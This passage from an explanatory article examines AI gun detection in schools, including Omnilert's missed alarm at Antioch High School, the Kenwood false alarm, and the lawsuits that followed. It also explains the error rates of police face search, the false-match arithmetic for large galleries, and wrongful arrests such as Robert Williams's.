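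According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The district says it sends alerts to principals only for awareness. It could instead withhold them until safety staff validate them, but this would delay warning people inside the building. Or it could replace the original image on every phone with the cancellation, so that anyone who opens the alert sees that it was cancelled.

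### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another, and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alarm before the shots.

Omnilert confirmed to Undark that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running the detection software. If that is right, no threshold could have helped, because the score depends only on what is in the picture. The Maryland Center for School Safety warns that no such system can detect a gun in a bag or waistband until someone takes it out.

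The company has since advised schools to run detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. This would close some gaps in coverage but also increase false alarms roughly in proportion to the number of cameras. Maryland's districts usually run detection on only some of a school's cameras and report licence fees of $100 to $300 per camera a year.

An alarm can also come too late. The Antioch gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Even if a camera had recorded the gun as he drew it, a review as slow as the district's at Kenwood would have finished after the shooting ended. Gun detection is most useful when someone carries a visible gun for a while before firing, for example while crossing a car park.

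The magazine Undark found little to no empirical proof that AI systems have prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in practice.

### Lawsuits over both kinds of error

Omnilert now faces lawsuits over a false alarm and a missed gun. The four Kenwood students filed theirs in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants include the company, the county, school officials and police officers. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, Eberhart (2026) presents the case as a test of whether vendors are responsible for their software's mistakes. The students allege unreasonable searches, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order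 stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

Omnilert has apologised for what the students went through and stressed that the district's staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The district told TMZ that it still uses the software in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

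In May 2026, a student wounded at Antioch sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that Omnilert failed to adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. These claims are also unproven.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce a vendor's risk of lawsuits over false alarms but increase its risk of lawsuits over missed guns. However, the Kenwood students' strongest evidence concerns what people did after the alert, and the Antioch claim is largely about what the company told its customers, so neither case is mainly about the threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly challenged Evolv's claims about its products after a student carried a knife through one of its scanners in Utica, New York, and later stabbed a classmate. Under a 2024 settlement, Evolv may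 not make unsupported claims about its products and had to let schools cancel their contracts.

### Face search as open-set recognition

Police also use camera footage to search for people. A face-search program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for a gallery of photos of known people, such as mugshots or driving-licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The person in the footage may not be in the gallery, so this is an open-set problem in which each person in the gallery is a known class.

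A face search program that always returns its nearest candidates will rank someone first even when the person isn't in the gallery, just as a softmax classifier must name a class. With a threshold on the similarity score, the program can return an empty list, just as a sigmoid classifier can give every class a low score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face search programs, evaluates them for two uses. In investigation, the program returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to examine. In identification, it returns only candidates that score above a threshold, and NIST measures two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return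 the right person.

The false positive rate grows with the gallery. If two different people pass the threshold with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, the rate for a gallery of N people is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If f were one in a million and the gallery held a million people, 63% of searches for someone outside the gallery would return at least one innocent person. Reducing this to 0.4% would require an f of about one in 250 million. The calculation is the same as for the school cameras, with comparisons in place of seconds.

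The next table compares the two ways of searching in an invented set of 1,000 searches, half of which are for people in the gallery. The threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 10%.

| Result | Always return the best candidate | Use a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right person | 480 | 450 |
| Wrong person | 520 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 548 |

The threshold removes nearly all the wrong answers, along with 30 correct ones. The results would be worse with blurred footage, because the right person's similarity score might fall below any threshold strict enough to exclude strangers. Investigators then have a reason to prefer the ranked list, which always includes a name to follow up, even though the first name is least reliable in these searches.

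A police force that sets its face search threshold using an average over everyone could expose some people to many more false matches than others. A 2019 NIST study found that one-to-many searches produced higher false positive rates for Black women, though not with every program. The programs with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

A ranked list can lead police to the wrong person, as it did when Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit in January 2020. Police were investigating the theft of watches from a shop, and a search based on a poor-quality still from the shop's video returned his old driving-licence photo. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked him out of a photo line-up. Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. In 2023, Detroit police arrested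 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

A line-up does not independently confirm a suspect chosen by face search. The program has already searched perhaps millions of photos for the person who looks most like the thief, so a witness who compares that person with five others chosen in the usual way is likely to pick the same face because of the same resemblance. A bigger gallery makes the problem worse, because the closest innocent match looks even more like the person in the footage. Under its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-search result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.
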